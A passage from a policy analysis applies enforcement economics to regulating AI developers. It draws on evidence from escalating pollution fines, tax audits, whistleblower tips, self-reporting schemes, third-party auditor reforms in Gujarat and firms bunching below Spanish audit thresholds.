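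The puzzle may be partly an illusion. In Norway, inspectors visit firms less than once a year and seldom fine the violators they catch, yet serious violations seem fairly rare. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found that minor violations, which the authorities treat leniently, are common there. Firms have good reason to expect punishment for serious violations, which are rarer. On this evidence, the ordinary deterrence condition explains much of what firms do.

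*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might overlook a developer's poor copyright summary as long as the developer cooperates on security. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a bargain from weak enforcement.

### Escalating penalties under the Clean Air Act

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), a study of how the EPA enforces American air pollution law, provides the most detailed estimate of what escalation achieves. The EPA and its state partners classify each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a "high priority violator", a status for serious or repeated violations. A plant can leave high priority status only after resolving every outstanding violation.

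For example, during work on a Texas refinery in 2011, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a benzene leak. Regulators gave the refinery high priority status. In 2012 it had another small release, of a kind it had also had before the leak. Regulators doubled the fine for this release because of the refinery's status. The refinery then invested twice in controlling and monitoring its pollution, and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

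The data cover about 108,000 plants from 2007 to 2013. An earlier draft by Blundell and colleagues gives these quarterly averages:

| | Compliant | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

In the researchers' model, a plant out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment. Investing costs money now but makes the plant more likely to return to compliance, where it faces fewer inspections and lower fines. The researchers estimated the costs that best explain when plants invested, then simulated what plants would do under other rules.

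If similar plants paid the same fine whether they were regular or high priority violators, and total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep pollution at its actual level without escalation, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines. Escalation makes such a difference because most plants fix their problems before they face the large fines.

The effect is larger when plants differ more. In the draft, damage rose by 167% when costs varied between plants, but by only 21% when all plants had the same costs. With equal fines, the plants most reluctant to invest stay in violation for years. Escalating fines more steeply than the EPA already did would add little, since doubling them for high-priority violators reduced damage by under 3%.

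The main limitation for a regulator deciding whom to inspect is that these simulations changed the fines and the other burdens of high priority status, but not the inspection rate for each status, so they can't show how much the extra inspections achieved. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans 2016) gives slightly more direct evidence of their effect. The EPA kept an internal list of high priority violators that had been slow to resolve their problems, and a plant's chance of violating fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after it first went on the list. But listing may have brought political and public pressure as well as closer scrutiny.

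Escalation also takes resources, which the simple models rarely account for. A regulator seldom has to carry out a threat against a firm that usually complies, but a frequent violator will test it. Shimshack and Ward point out that regulators must therefore spend more to maintain the same threat against frequent violators. If three of the example regulator's small developers needed yearly follow-up inspections, these would use three of the seven inspections it has for small firms.

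### How long the effect of an inspection lasts

If an inspection changes a firm's conduct for years, the regulator can wait before inspecting it again. *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) compared audited Finnish firms with similar unaudited ones. Audited firms reported 12% more profit on average. The increase appeared immediately and lasted for all five years of follow-up. It came mostly from firms that auditors had found breaking the rules.

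The tax office chose firms that looked risky, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched audited firms with unaudited ones. Both groups had followed similar trends for four years before the audit. The results apply to small and medium-sized firms, since the largest had no close matches. Harju and colleagues also cite an American study in which firms avoided tax more aggressively for a while after an audit, so a lasting improvement isn't guaranteed.

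Audits also raised the likelihood of bankruptcy by 39%, from a base of 4.6%, and the whole increase came from firms that had broken the rules. An AI regulator might welcome the closure of a start-up that could survive only by skipping safety work. But the start-up's model weights could then be sold or leaked, so the regulator would need to know where they went.

Being inspected seems to affect firms more than being told to expect inspections. Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* reports a small Norwegian experiment that assigned environmental audits at random. Telling firms to expect more audits had no effect, but auditing them substantially raised their later compliance. In a laboratory study of tax reporting, Bruttel and Friehe (2010) found that the audit rates and fines people had faced in the past still influenced what they declared after the rules changed.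 The effects of a lenient first few years of AI enforcement could therefore be hard to undo.

Five years is long enough for one AI developer to release about ten main models. The Finnish firms probably kept reporting more because bookkeeping is a routine, and improvements to a developer's access controls or incident logs may last for the same reason. An inspection may have a less lasting effect on whether a developer delays a release for a safety test, because that is a new decision each time.

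### What a record says about the next model

Suppose that 20% of small developers are breaking a safety rule and that inspections find 80% of violations. If an inspector finds nothing at a developer, the chance that it is violating falls from 20% to about 5%. Suppose also that each new model brings a 50% chance that the developer's past conduct no longer matters, in which case its chance of violating returns to 20%. The value of its record then fades quickly:

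| Result of the inspection | Chance of violation now | One model later | Four models later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | 5% | 12% | 19% |
| Violation found and not fixed | 100% | 60% | 25% |

After two years, a clean inspection provides almost no evidence about the current model, though a known violation is still slightly informative. The 50% figure is a guess, and the regulator could estimate it by inspecting a few developers twice in quick succession. Unless the true figure is much lower, a clean record should reduce a developer's inspection probability for about a year at most.

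A clean record can also mislead, because a developer may comply while compliance costs little and break the rule when the stakes are highest. In the worked example, a firm whose compliance cost is only 2 obeys the rule even in the light group, where the expected fine is 2.4. It might pass every inspection for years, then break the rule when it has a model so valuable that delaying it for a safety test would cost 10.

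The threat of more inspections later does little to deter such a firm. After the firm releases the valuable model, the firm's compliance cost falls back to 2 and it obeys the rule in either group. To deter the violation, the regulator would need an 83% chance of inspecting that release. Inspection probabilities should therefore rise with what is at stake in a release, whatever the developer's record.

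Escalation is also a weak deterrent for firms that may not survive. In the worked example, a firm in the heavy group gains from complying only if its discount factor is at least 0.8. A start-up with a 15% chance of failing in any period has an effective discount factor of 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, so it violates in both groups. Many small AI developers probably have at least a 15% chance of failing in a given year.

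An AI regulator that finds a violation can make records more useful by auditing the developer's earlier years. Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment in which people caught cheating were audited for either later years or earlier ones. Compliance was lower when the extra audits covered later years, because people could cheat until they were caught and then comply while the audits lasted. Factory inspectors usually can't measure last year's smoke, but an AI regulator could require developers to keep the weights and test records of retired models. If it could still punish a violation two years later, a 21% yearly chance of inspection would become a 38% chance of at least one inspection over the two years.

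A new developer has no record. If it starts in the light group, a violator can escape the heavy group by closing down and founding another company. In the worked example, the firm would pay up to 10.4 to do this, slightly more than the cost of complying for one period. If every newcomer starts in the heavy group, honest start-ups are inspected more often than established rivals in the light group. A reasonable compromise is to give newcomers the average inspection probability for developers of their type, and to make a company's record follow its founders and model weights into any new company.

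Regulators can make mistakes too, so no status should be permanent. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a version of the model that adds a group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. Adding this group can greatly reduce violations if inspectors are always right. But if they sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the group and the regulator has to inspect them all.

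### Whether the record belongs to the firm, the model or the practice

Texas keeps separate environmental scores for each plant and for the firm that owns it, so a violation at one plant can lead to inspections at the firm's other plants. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) studied 7,379 Texas plants from 2012 to 2020. Most violations were procedural, such as storing toxic waste incorrectly, and plants with the same owner tended to have similar records.

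The researchers fitted a model to these data and simulated raising the average chance of inspection by 10 percentage points. For firms with several plants, using the extra inspections on plants with bad scores reduced the estimated social cost of pollution by 55%, compared with ignoring scores. Using them on plants whose owners had bad scores reduced it by 76%.

Only about 9 points of that 76% came from better information about where to look. The rest came from deterrence, because an owner that neglected one plant risked more inspections at all its plants. That deterrence depends partly on the regulator's commitment.

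A developer's models probably have even more in common than a firm's plants, because the same managers and engineers produce them using the same test procedures. The Texas results therefore support basing a developer's inspection probability on the whole firm's record. A record attached only to a model would disappear when the developer replaced that model, perhaps within six months. With a firm-wide record, a developer that neglected a minor product could face an inspection of its flagship model as a result.

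Records of particular safety practices are more useful for deciding what to examine. If inspectors find that a developer let too many employees copy its model weights, they should check access controls at the next visit, even if the developer has a new model by then. They have less reason to expect problems with its tests for biological risks. These records also give the regulator a clear condition for ending the extra inspections. The developer would have to show on its next model that it had fixed the practice, much as American plants must resolve every violation before they leave high priority status. The regulator might require fewer visits if the developer had reported the problem itself.

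A model's violation record should stay with it when other companies build on it. A small firm with no violations of its own may inherit a known flaw by adapting an open-weight model. The regulator should then check every company that offers a version of that model, but count the violation against a firm that adapted it only if the firm knew about the flaw or should have found it.

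## Tips, self-reports and outside auditors

A compliance record contains only what inspectors have already found. Employees, customers and private auditors may know about a violation long before an inspector does, and the developer often knows first. A regulator with eight inspections a year can use information from all of them to choose which developers to inspect, but it has to allow for their reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

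### Tips from employees and customers

The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can anonymously send a report and supporting documents in any EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which the Office can ask follow-up questions without learning the person's name. The Office has three months to say what it is doing about a report, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. Before then, they had to rely mainly on the Office keeping their identity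 confidential.

Companies that build products on another company's model, known as downstream providers, can complain through a separate channel if they think the model's provider has broken its duties on documentation, copyright, security or risk. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to sign the complaint, give contact details and provide enough information for officials to assess it.

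Even fairly unreliable tips can make inspections much more productive. Suppose 8 of the example regulator's 40 developers are breaking a safety rule. In a given year, the regulator receives a tip about 30% of those eight. It also receives a tip about 5% of the other 32, perhaps because an employee has misunderstood the rule or holds a grudge. That makes four tips a year on average, and 60% of them are right. If inspections find 80% of violations, inspecting the four developers named will find 1.9 violations on average, compared with 0.6 from inspecting four developers chosen by lottery.

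The absence of a tip is much less informative. Of the developers that nobody has complained about, 16% are breaking the rule, only slightly below the overall rate of 20%. A regulator that inspected only after tips would never reach most of the violators.

### Following up a tip

Inspectors can also miss wrongdoing after a tip sends them to the right firm. Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying investors "profits" out of other investors' money. Between June 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008, the SEC, the American financial regulator, received six substantive complaints about his business. It conducted three examinations and two investigations without discovering the fraud, according to its inspector general's findings, quoted in beSpacific's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. The inspector general found no evidence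 that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff involved.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) explains what went wrong in two of the examinations. In May 2003 a hedge fund manager, whom SEC staff considered highly credible, sent a detailed complaint questioning, among other things, whether the market was big enough for the $8–10 billion of trading that Madoff claimed to do. The SEC had no formal procedure for handling tips, and more than six months passed before examiners started work on the complaint. They then looked for front-running (trading just ahead of a customer's large order to profit from the change in price), which was their team's speciality but was not mentioned in the complaint.

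The second examination began with emails expressing concern, which examiners found in 2004 while inspecting another firm. Managers then waited eight months for a particular examiner who was supposed to understand options trading. This team also concentrated on front-running and a similar offence. Neither team knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it.

Both teams relied on what Madoff told them. They had clients' names and addresses but contacted none of them, and one team believed that doing so might make it legally liable. The first team planned to write to the industry's own regulator for trading records but never sent the letter. Experts working for the inspector general later repeated parts of the examinations with outside records and showed that those records would have exposed the fraud.

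The six complaints stand out partly because we now know they were right. The SEC receives hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, more than any agency could examine. In this case, though, it did choose the right firm, more than once. The tips raised the inspection probability to 100%, but the detection rate stayed close to zero.

The inspector general recommended that the SEC assess each tip within 30 days, start any resulting examination within 60, choose examiners who understand the allegation, and check a sample of transactions with an independent third party. An AI regulator could adopt all four recommendations. If an employee reports that a developer invented the results of an outside safety test, inspectors should ask the outside tester. If the tip concerns an undisclosed training run, they can ask the company that rented out the computers for its records. Speed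 matters even more than it did with Madoff, because a developer may replace the model within six months.

### Malicious tips and harms that nobody sees

If companies learn that a tip leads to an inspection, some will use tips against their rivals. Suppose tips about compliant developers become four times as common, so that 20% of compliant developers are reported each year. The example regulator would then receive almost nine tips a year, which is more than the number of inspections it can carry out, and only 27% of the tips would be right. Following them would be hardly better than choosing developers at random.

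The AI Office's complaint channel requires a name and reasons, which makes false complaints riskier to file and easier to dismiss. A named complainant can still have a selfish motive, such as pressing for a lower price in a contract dispute. Requiring names in the whistleblower tool would frighten off the employees it exists for, so the regulator has to test their tips by asking for details through the secure inbox. Someone who has seen falsified test results can usually say who ran the test and where the files are. The regulator can also start with a small check, such as an information request about the one fact in dispute, and save full inspections for tips that still seem credible afterwards.

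People also tend to report harms they can see. A downstream provider will notice missing documentation or a model that gives its customers bad answers, but probably not that too many of the developer's employees can copy the model's weights. Only a few people inside the company may know that an unreleased model helped with a biological weapon during testing. At a firm of ten, where perhaps two people know about a problem, the employer could easily guess who sent an anonymous report. Tips are therefore likely to draw inspectors towards large companies and everyday complaints, so the regulator should limit how many of its eight inspections are based on them.

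American protection for AI whistleblowers varies by state. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the employee who reported, while New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### How confessions save inspections

A developer that has broken a rule usually knows more about it than any employee or customer. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a regulator can get violators to confess without weakening deterrence. It charges those who confess a reduced penalty, equal to what they would expect to pay on average if they stayed silent. In the terms used earlier, where p is the inspection probability, d the detection rate and F the fine, the reduced penalty r is

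r = p × d × F

Suppose the example regulator has seven inspections for its 35 small developers, so each has a 20% chance of being inspected. If an inspection catches 80% of violations and the fine is €15 million, a violator that stays silent expects to lose €2.4 million. Ten of the 35 have each gained more than that by releasing a model without a required safety test. The other 25 would have gained less, so they ran the test.

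The regulator now offers to settle for just under €2.4 million with any developer that confesses. The ten violators do slightly better by confessing. The offer doesn't tempt the other 25 to break the rule, because a violation still costs almost what it did before. The regulator no longer has to inspect the ten, so it can give each of the other 25 the same 20% chance of inspection with five inspections instead of seven. It also learns about all ten violations, whereas seven random inspections would have found 1.6 on average.

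The regulator can use the two spare inspections to increase deterrence. Spreading seven inspections over the 25 developers that have not confessed gives each a 28% chance of inspection. This raises the expected penalty to about €3.4 million, and the regulator can raise the penalty for confessing to match. Suppose two of the ten violators had gained only €3 million each. They will now comply instead of confessing, so the seven inspections are spread over 27 developers and the chance falls to 26%, which is still enough to deter those two.

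Kaplow and Shavell point out that confession also benefits people who dislike risk, because they pay a known, moderate sum instead of risking a ruinous one. They also find that confession saves the regulator more work when inspectors often miss violations, because it would otherwise need more inspections to maintain the same threat. If every violator confesses, anyone whom inspectors later penalise must be innocent, so the regulator should be especially careful about those cases.

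Confessions save nothing if inspectors keep a constant watch. Police monitoring a road must stay there however many drivers admit to speeding, and two permanent supervisors at a large AI developer would cost just as much after a confession. The saving also shrinks if confessions take a lot of work to process. At a 20% inspection probability, confessions save resources only if handling one takes less than about a quarter of the work of an inspection. A full inspection takes almost five person-years, so this condition is easy to meet.

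Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are usually too small to work. In this example the discount has to be 84%. A regulator that offered a third off the fine would attract only violators that thought they had at least a two-in-three chance of being caught. Even with the right discount, some developers will stay silent because they don't realise they have broken a rule, underestimate the risk of being caught, or have good reason to believe their violation is unusually hard to find.

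The theory also concerns only finished acts, where the developer already has the gain. Suppose a small developer is still making €10 million from a violation, and the regulator would take all of that away if it found out. If the developer stays silent, it has a 16% chance of losing the €10 million and paying the €15 million fine, an expected loss of €4 million. Confessing would cost it €10 million even if the regulator charged no penalty. Confession schemes therefore suit past events, such as a skipped test or a security breach, much better than a profitable practice that the developer would have to stop.

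### Incident reports and the need to test for silence

American states require developers to report incidents and penalize those that don't, rather than reducing penalties for those that report their own violations. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft. Short deadlines are useful because the sooner officials hear about a theft of model weights, the more they may be able to do about it.

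A developer deciding whether to report an incident will compare the consequences of reporting with those of silence. Reporting may not lead to a fine, since an incident isn't necessarily a violation, but it can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and an inspection. If the state discovers one in four hidden incidents, a $1 million fine gives silence an expected cost of $250,000. New York's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and such a company might willingly pay $250,000 to avoid a week of bad headlines. In the earlier example of a large developer whose reports made an inspection more likely, the fine for hiding an incident had to exceed €192 million. The American fines are far too small to produce honest reporting by themselves. Reporting will depend much more on whether managers expect an employee or a victim to reveal the incident anyway.

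The regulator must also inspect some developers that have reported nothing. In the formula for confessions, p is the probability that a developer that stays silent will be inspected. If the regulator inspects only developers that report incidents, p is zero, and no violator would pay anything to confess.

A developer might also admit to a minor violation to hide a serious one. Kaplow and Shavell show that a regulator can prevent this by ensuring that the developer saves no more by confessing to the lesser violation than the extra penalty for the greater one multiplied by the chance that inspectors find it. Suppose a large developer could settle a serious violation for €50 million and a minor one for €5 million, and the full fine is €300 million. Confessing only to the minor one saves it €45 million, but it pays another €295 million if inspectors find the serious one. If an inspection has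 an 80% chance of finding the serious violation, the regulator needs an inspection probability of at least 19% (45 ÷ (0.8 × 295)) to make the partial confession unprofitable. For a developer that had confessed nothing, it would need 21%. Admitting to a minor incident should therefore barely reduce a developer's chance of inspection.

It is sometimes suspicious when a developer reports no incidents. If developers of a certain size report an average of three incidents a year, an honest developer of that size has only a 5% chance of having none to report in a given year. But if the average is one every three years, as it might be for the most serious incidents, 72% of honest developers will have none to report in a given year. A regulator that wants to treat a lack of reports as a warning sign should therefore ask for reports of minor incidents and near misses too. When inspectors visit a developer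 that has reported nothing, they can check its internal incident logs and interview staff to look for unreported incidents.

### Auditors whom the inspected firm chooses

Private auditors can visit every developer every year, which a small regulator can't. But auditors have a reason to please the developer that hires them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested in Gujarat whether different rules would make such auditors honest. Doubling the number of government inspections there had achieved little.

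Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a private firm to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type.

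The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, so the plant had no control over the money.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
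- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the engineers' and less to the others.

To check how honest auditors were under the usual system, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. About 44% of the engineers' readings were over the legal limit, but only 16% of the auditors' were. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

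The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the extremely high readings from a few plants, though they believe those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, probably because the regulator seldom pursued plants only slightly above it.

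The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Auditors in the usual system also became more accurate soon after engineers re-checked one of their plants, which suggests that re-checking helped too. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone re-checks the readings.

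### Who picks and pays AI auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits by auditors with technical expertise in AI safety, who must assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the developer hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state, according to Carahsoft.

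These rules should help, since outsiders can at least criticise a published report. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient this year, which was the main incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. A ban on other financial ties doesn't remove that incentive, and a fee fixed in advance wouldn't either.

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a similar promise, agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The companies presumably choose and pay the auditors themselves. The minimum standards for internal controls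 aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what those standards require.

It is less clear who will re-check the auditors' work under either arrangement. Illinois officials will receive the reports, but Gujarat's regulator also received reports and gave them little more than a formal review because it didn't trust them.

A state could copy the Gujarat reforms fairly closely. It would approve a list of auditors, assign them by lot, collect a fee from each developer and pay the auditors itself. Finding enough auditors would be difficult. Few people can judge the safety of the most advanced models, and many of those already work for the developers or hope to. If only three firms are competent, one of them may have a conflict of interest for almost any developer. Choosing between the other two by lot would still stop the developer from picking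 the more lenient one.

### Stretching eight inspections by re-checking audits

Re-checking a sample of audits lets a small regulator influence many more developers than it can inspect. Suppose private auditors examine all 40 of the example regulator's developers every year. Re-checking an audit takes a quarter as much work as a full inspection, because the auditor has already arranged access and written down the tests. With the work of two full inspections, the regulator can re-check eight audits, or 20%, the same share as in Gujarat, and still have six full inspections left.

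Suppose also that eight developers are breaking a safety rule and that a private audit uncovers half of all violations. In Gujarat, auditors under the usual system reported about 35% as many violations as there really were, and under the new rules about 86%. If AI auditors reported the same shares of what they uncovered, and the regulator chose its full inspections by lottery, the results would be as follows:

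| Plan | Violators found a year |
|---|---|
| 8 full inspections, no private audits | 1.3 |
| 8 full inspections, auditors chosen by developers and never re-checked | 2.5 |
| 6 full inspections, 8 re-checks, auditors chosen and paid under the Gujarat rules | 4.0 |

The last plan gives up two full inspections and still finds three times as many violators as inspections alone. Each violator has about a 50% chance of being caught, so a small developer facing a €15 million fine would expect to lose €7.5 million from a violation, compared with €2.4 million under the plain lottery. That isn't enough to deter a violation worth €10 million unless the regulator also takes away the gain.

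One re-check can affect more developers than one inspection because it tests an auditor who is responsible for several. If five audit firms examine eight developers each, the regulator has an 86% chance of re-checking at least one report from a firm that falsifies all eight, but only a 20% chance of catching a firm that falsifies one. Suppose a firm earns €1 million per audit and would lose all eight contracts if caught. Its expected loss from one false report is €1.6 million, and a developer with €10 million at stake could pay it more than that. The regulator therefore also needs heavy fines for auditors, or the power to ban them for years.

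These figures depend on guesses, above all that an audit uncovers half of all violations and that a re-check takes little work. If a re-check took as much work as a full inspection, eight of them would use up the year's budget. The regulator can reduce the work by requiring auditors to preserve the exact version of the model they tested, along with their questions and its answers. Inspectors could then repeat part of the test months later. Re-checks of things that change quickly, such as who has access to the weights, would have to follow the audit within days, as the engineers' visits did in Gujarat.

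The regulator should also use the results to decide where its remaining inspections go. If nearly all of one auditor's clients pass by a narrow margin, as in Gujarat, inspectors should visit some of those clients themselves.

### When a public body should do the audit itself

An earlier proposal, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), would reserve the most dangerous tests for public bodies. It compares nine American systems for auditing high-risk industries. It divides an audit into designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and uses three steps to decide who should do each part.

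A government should first ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if it involves sensitive information, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, if the risks are uncertain, or if a failure would hurt outsiders. The government should then ask who has, or could build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Finally, it should assign each part of the audit, putting independence first in critical audits and efficiency first in the rest.

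Existing systems roughly follow this pattern. Public bodies take part in every stage of aviation audits. For computer security at nuclear plants, public bodies judge the audit but share the collection of evidence with the plants' staff, as Stein and colleagues describe. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private auditors could examine companies' management and security and test models through the interface customers use. The public body might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States.

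The comparison describes how governments have divided the work but doesn't show which division produced the best audits. It assumes that a system works well when the auditor suits the risk. The evidence from Gujarat separately gives some support to the emphasis on auditor independence, though measuring smoke is much simpler than judging an AI model. Governments also have a practical reason to run the most sensitive tests themselves, since every private firm that receives a model's weights is another place from which someone could steal them.

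The example regulator could divide the work this way even with its small staff. It would use five full inspections a year to evaluate the large developers' models itself and leave the rest of the auditing to private firms. In place of the other three inspections, it could do 12 re-checks, which would cover 30% of the private audits.

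## Thresholds and the developers who stay just below them

Any plan that inspects large developers more often than small ones needs a rule for deciding which are large. The usual rule is a threshold, such as annual revenue of €500 million. If the example regulator fully inspects its five large developers every year, a company just below the threshold can expect a full inspection only about every 12 years, even if its models and customers are similar to those of a company just above it.

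Economists call a jump like this a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) uses the word for taxes that change suddenly when a person or firm changes its behaviour slightly. Legal duties or inspections that increase above a size threshold also create a notch, and firms near it have a reason to stay below it. If many do, more firms than expected will report a size just below the threshold, which economists call excess bunching.

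### How economists measure bunching

Researchers can't observe how large a firm would have been without the threshold, so they estimate it from firms further from the threshold. They sort firms into narrow bands by size and count the firms in each. Small firms are more common than large ones, so the count normally falls smoothly as size rises. They leave out the bands around the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the others, and use the curve to predict how many firms the omitted bands would contain without the threshold.

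The actual count of firms may be higher than predicted just below the threshold and lower than predicted just above it. If firms only moved from above the threshold to below it, the excess should equal the shortfall. Researchers therefore extend the left-out range upwards until the two match.

They can then turn the excess into an amount of money:

average reduction = excess firms ÷ expected firms per euro of revenue at the threshold

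Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 firms for every €100,000 of revenue near the threshold, and there are 500 extra firms just below it. A band €50,000 wide would normally contain 500 firms, so the average reduction in revenue is €50,000. That average includes firms that could have gained by dropping below the threshold but didn't. For example, some firms report revenue only a few euros above a threshold, although a tiny reduction would have spared them the extra scrutiny. If half of the firms with an obvious reason to drop below the threshold stay above it, the other half must have reduced their revenue by about €100,000 each.

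### Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit

The most detailed evidence on firms avoiding closer inspection comes from Spain. Since 1995 the Spanish tax office has had a Large Taxpayers Unit for firms with annual revenue above €6.01 million (1 billion pesetas). Crossing that line changes little except how closely the tax office examines a firm. Firms on both sides pay the same tax rates, file the same information and go through the same computer checks, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they tend to be better qualified.

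In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms bunch below this line to avoid the unit. They used the financial statements that Spanish firms must file. After removing unreliable records, they had 285,570 yearly reports from 1995 to 2007, all from firms with revenue between about €3 million and €9 million. The full database covered 61% to 86% of firms of roughly that size, depending on the year.

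Firms that could gain from moving below the threshold reduced their reported revenue by €121,000 on average, or about 2%, according to the final estimates in the study's online appendix. Other reasonable choices of curve and range gave averages between €106,000 and €151,000. The firms that moved reduced it by much more, between €382,000 and €520,000, or 6 to 9%. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the firms that could gain from moving did not. Perhaps they couldn't hide sales from their customers and staff, or didn't think it worth the trouble.

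Fear of auditors seems to have affected firms more than a tax break did. Small firms paid 30% corporate tax instead of 35% on part of their profits, and the revenue limit for the lower rate changed several times. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching below that limit except in 2004, when it almost coincided with the auditors' revenue threshold. However, the lower rate saved a firm at most about €6,000 a year, so the comparison doesn't show that firms always care more about avoiding inspectors than about avoiding taxes.

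Bunching was strongest where auditors could check a firm's figures against someone else's. The average reduction was €203,000 in specialised construction, where most customers are businesses that record what they buy, and €81,000 in retail, where customers have little reason to keep receipts. More auditors are a greater threat to a firm whose sales leave records. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with something to hide would try hardest to avoid a regulator that could check its answers against the records of a cloud company or an outside tester.

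### Misreporting or shrinking

A firm can get below a revenue threshold by selling less or by hiding some of its sales. In an earlier version of the study, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) distinguish the two by comparing what firms on each side of the threshold report spending on materials and wages.

Firms that really shrink should be more productive than the naturally smaller firms around them, so materials and wages would each be a smaller share of revenue just below the line than just above it. Firms that only hide sales still pay for all their materials and workers, so both shares would be larger just below the line. A firm that hides sales may also overstate its purchases to reduce its profit tax and value-added tax, and hide wages to avoid payroll tax.

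| Explanation | Materials as a share of revenue when crossing the line upwards | Wages as a share of revenue when crossing the line upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Firms sell less | Rises | Rises |
| Firms hide sales | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hide sales and wages and exaggerate purchases | Falls | Rises |
| Spanish data | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The Spanish data are consistent with firms misreporting all three. They don't prove that every firm did so, because firms chose which side of the line to be on. For example, firms with many employees might find it harder to hide sales and so be more common above the line. But firms in industries with larger workforces did not bunch less below the line, which makes this explanation unlikely.

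It matters to an AI regulator whether a developer stays below a threshold by training a smaller model, which may reduce the danger, or by reporting a false figure, which only reduces the chance that anyone will notice the danger.

### Why the Spanish results favour wider monitoring

Firms above the line also seem to report more honestly. In the 2015 version of the study, taxable profit averaged about 5% of revenue below the line and 6% above it. The gap continued well beyond the sizes that bunching affects, so dishonest firms gathering below the line probably don't explain all of it.

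If closer monitoring works, extending it to smaller firms could be worthwhile. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez calculated that the unit had 125 highly qualified auditors, each earning €60,000 to €80,000 a year, for about 30,000 firms, which comes to €250 to €333 per firm. They estimated that adding one more firm would save society between €3,300 and €57,000, and even the low estimate is about ten times the cost. The savings come from firms wasting fewer resources on evasion, such as the work of keeping two sets of accounts. The estimate leaves out the extra tax because it only moves money from the firm to the state.

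The calculation counts only auditors' pay as a cost and depends on rough estimates of what evasion costs firms. The published version still concludes that extending strict monitoring to smaller firms would bring substantial gains.

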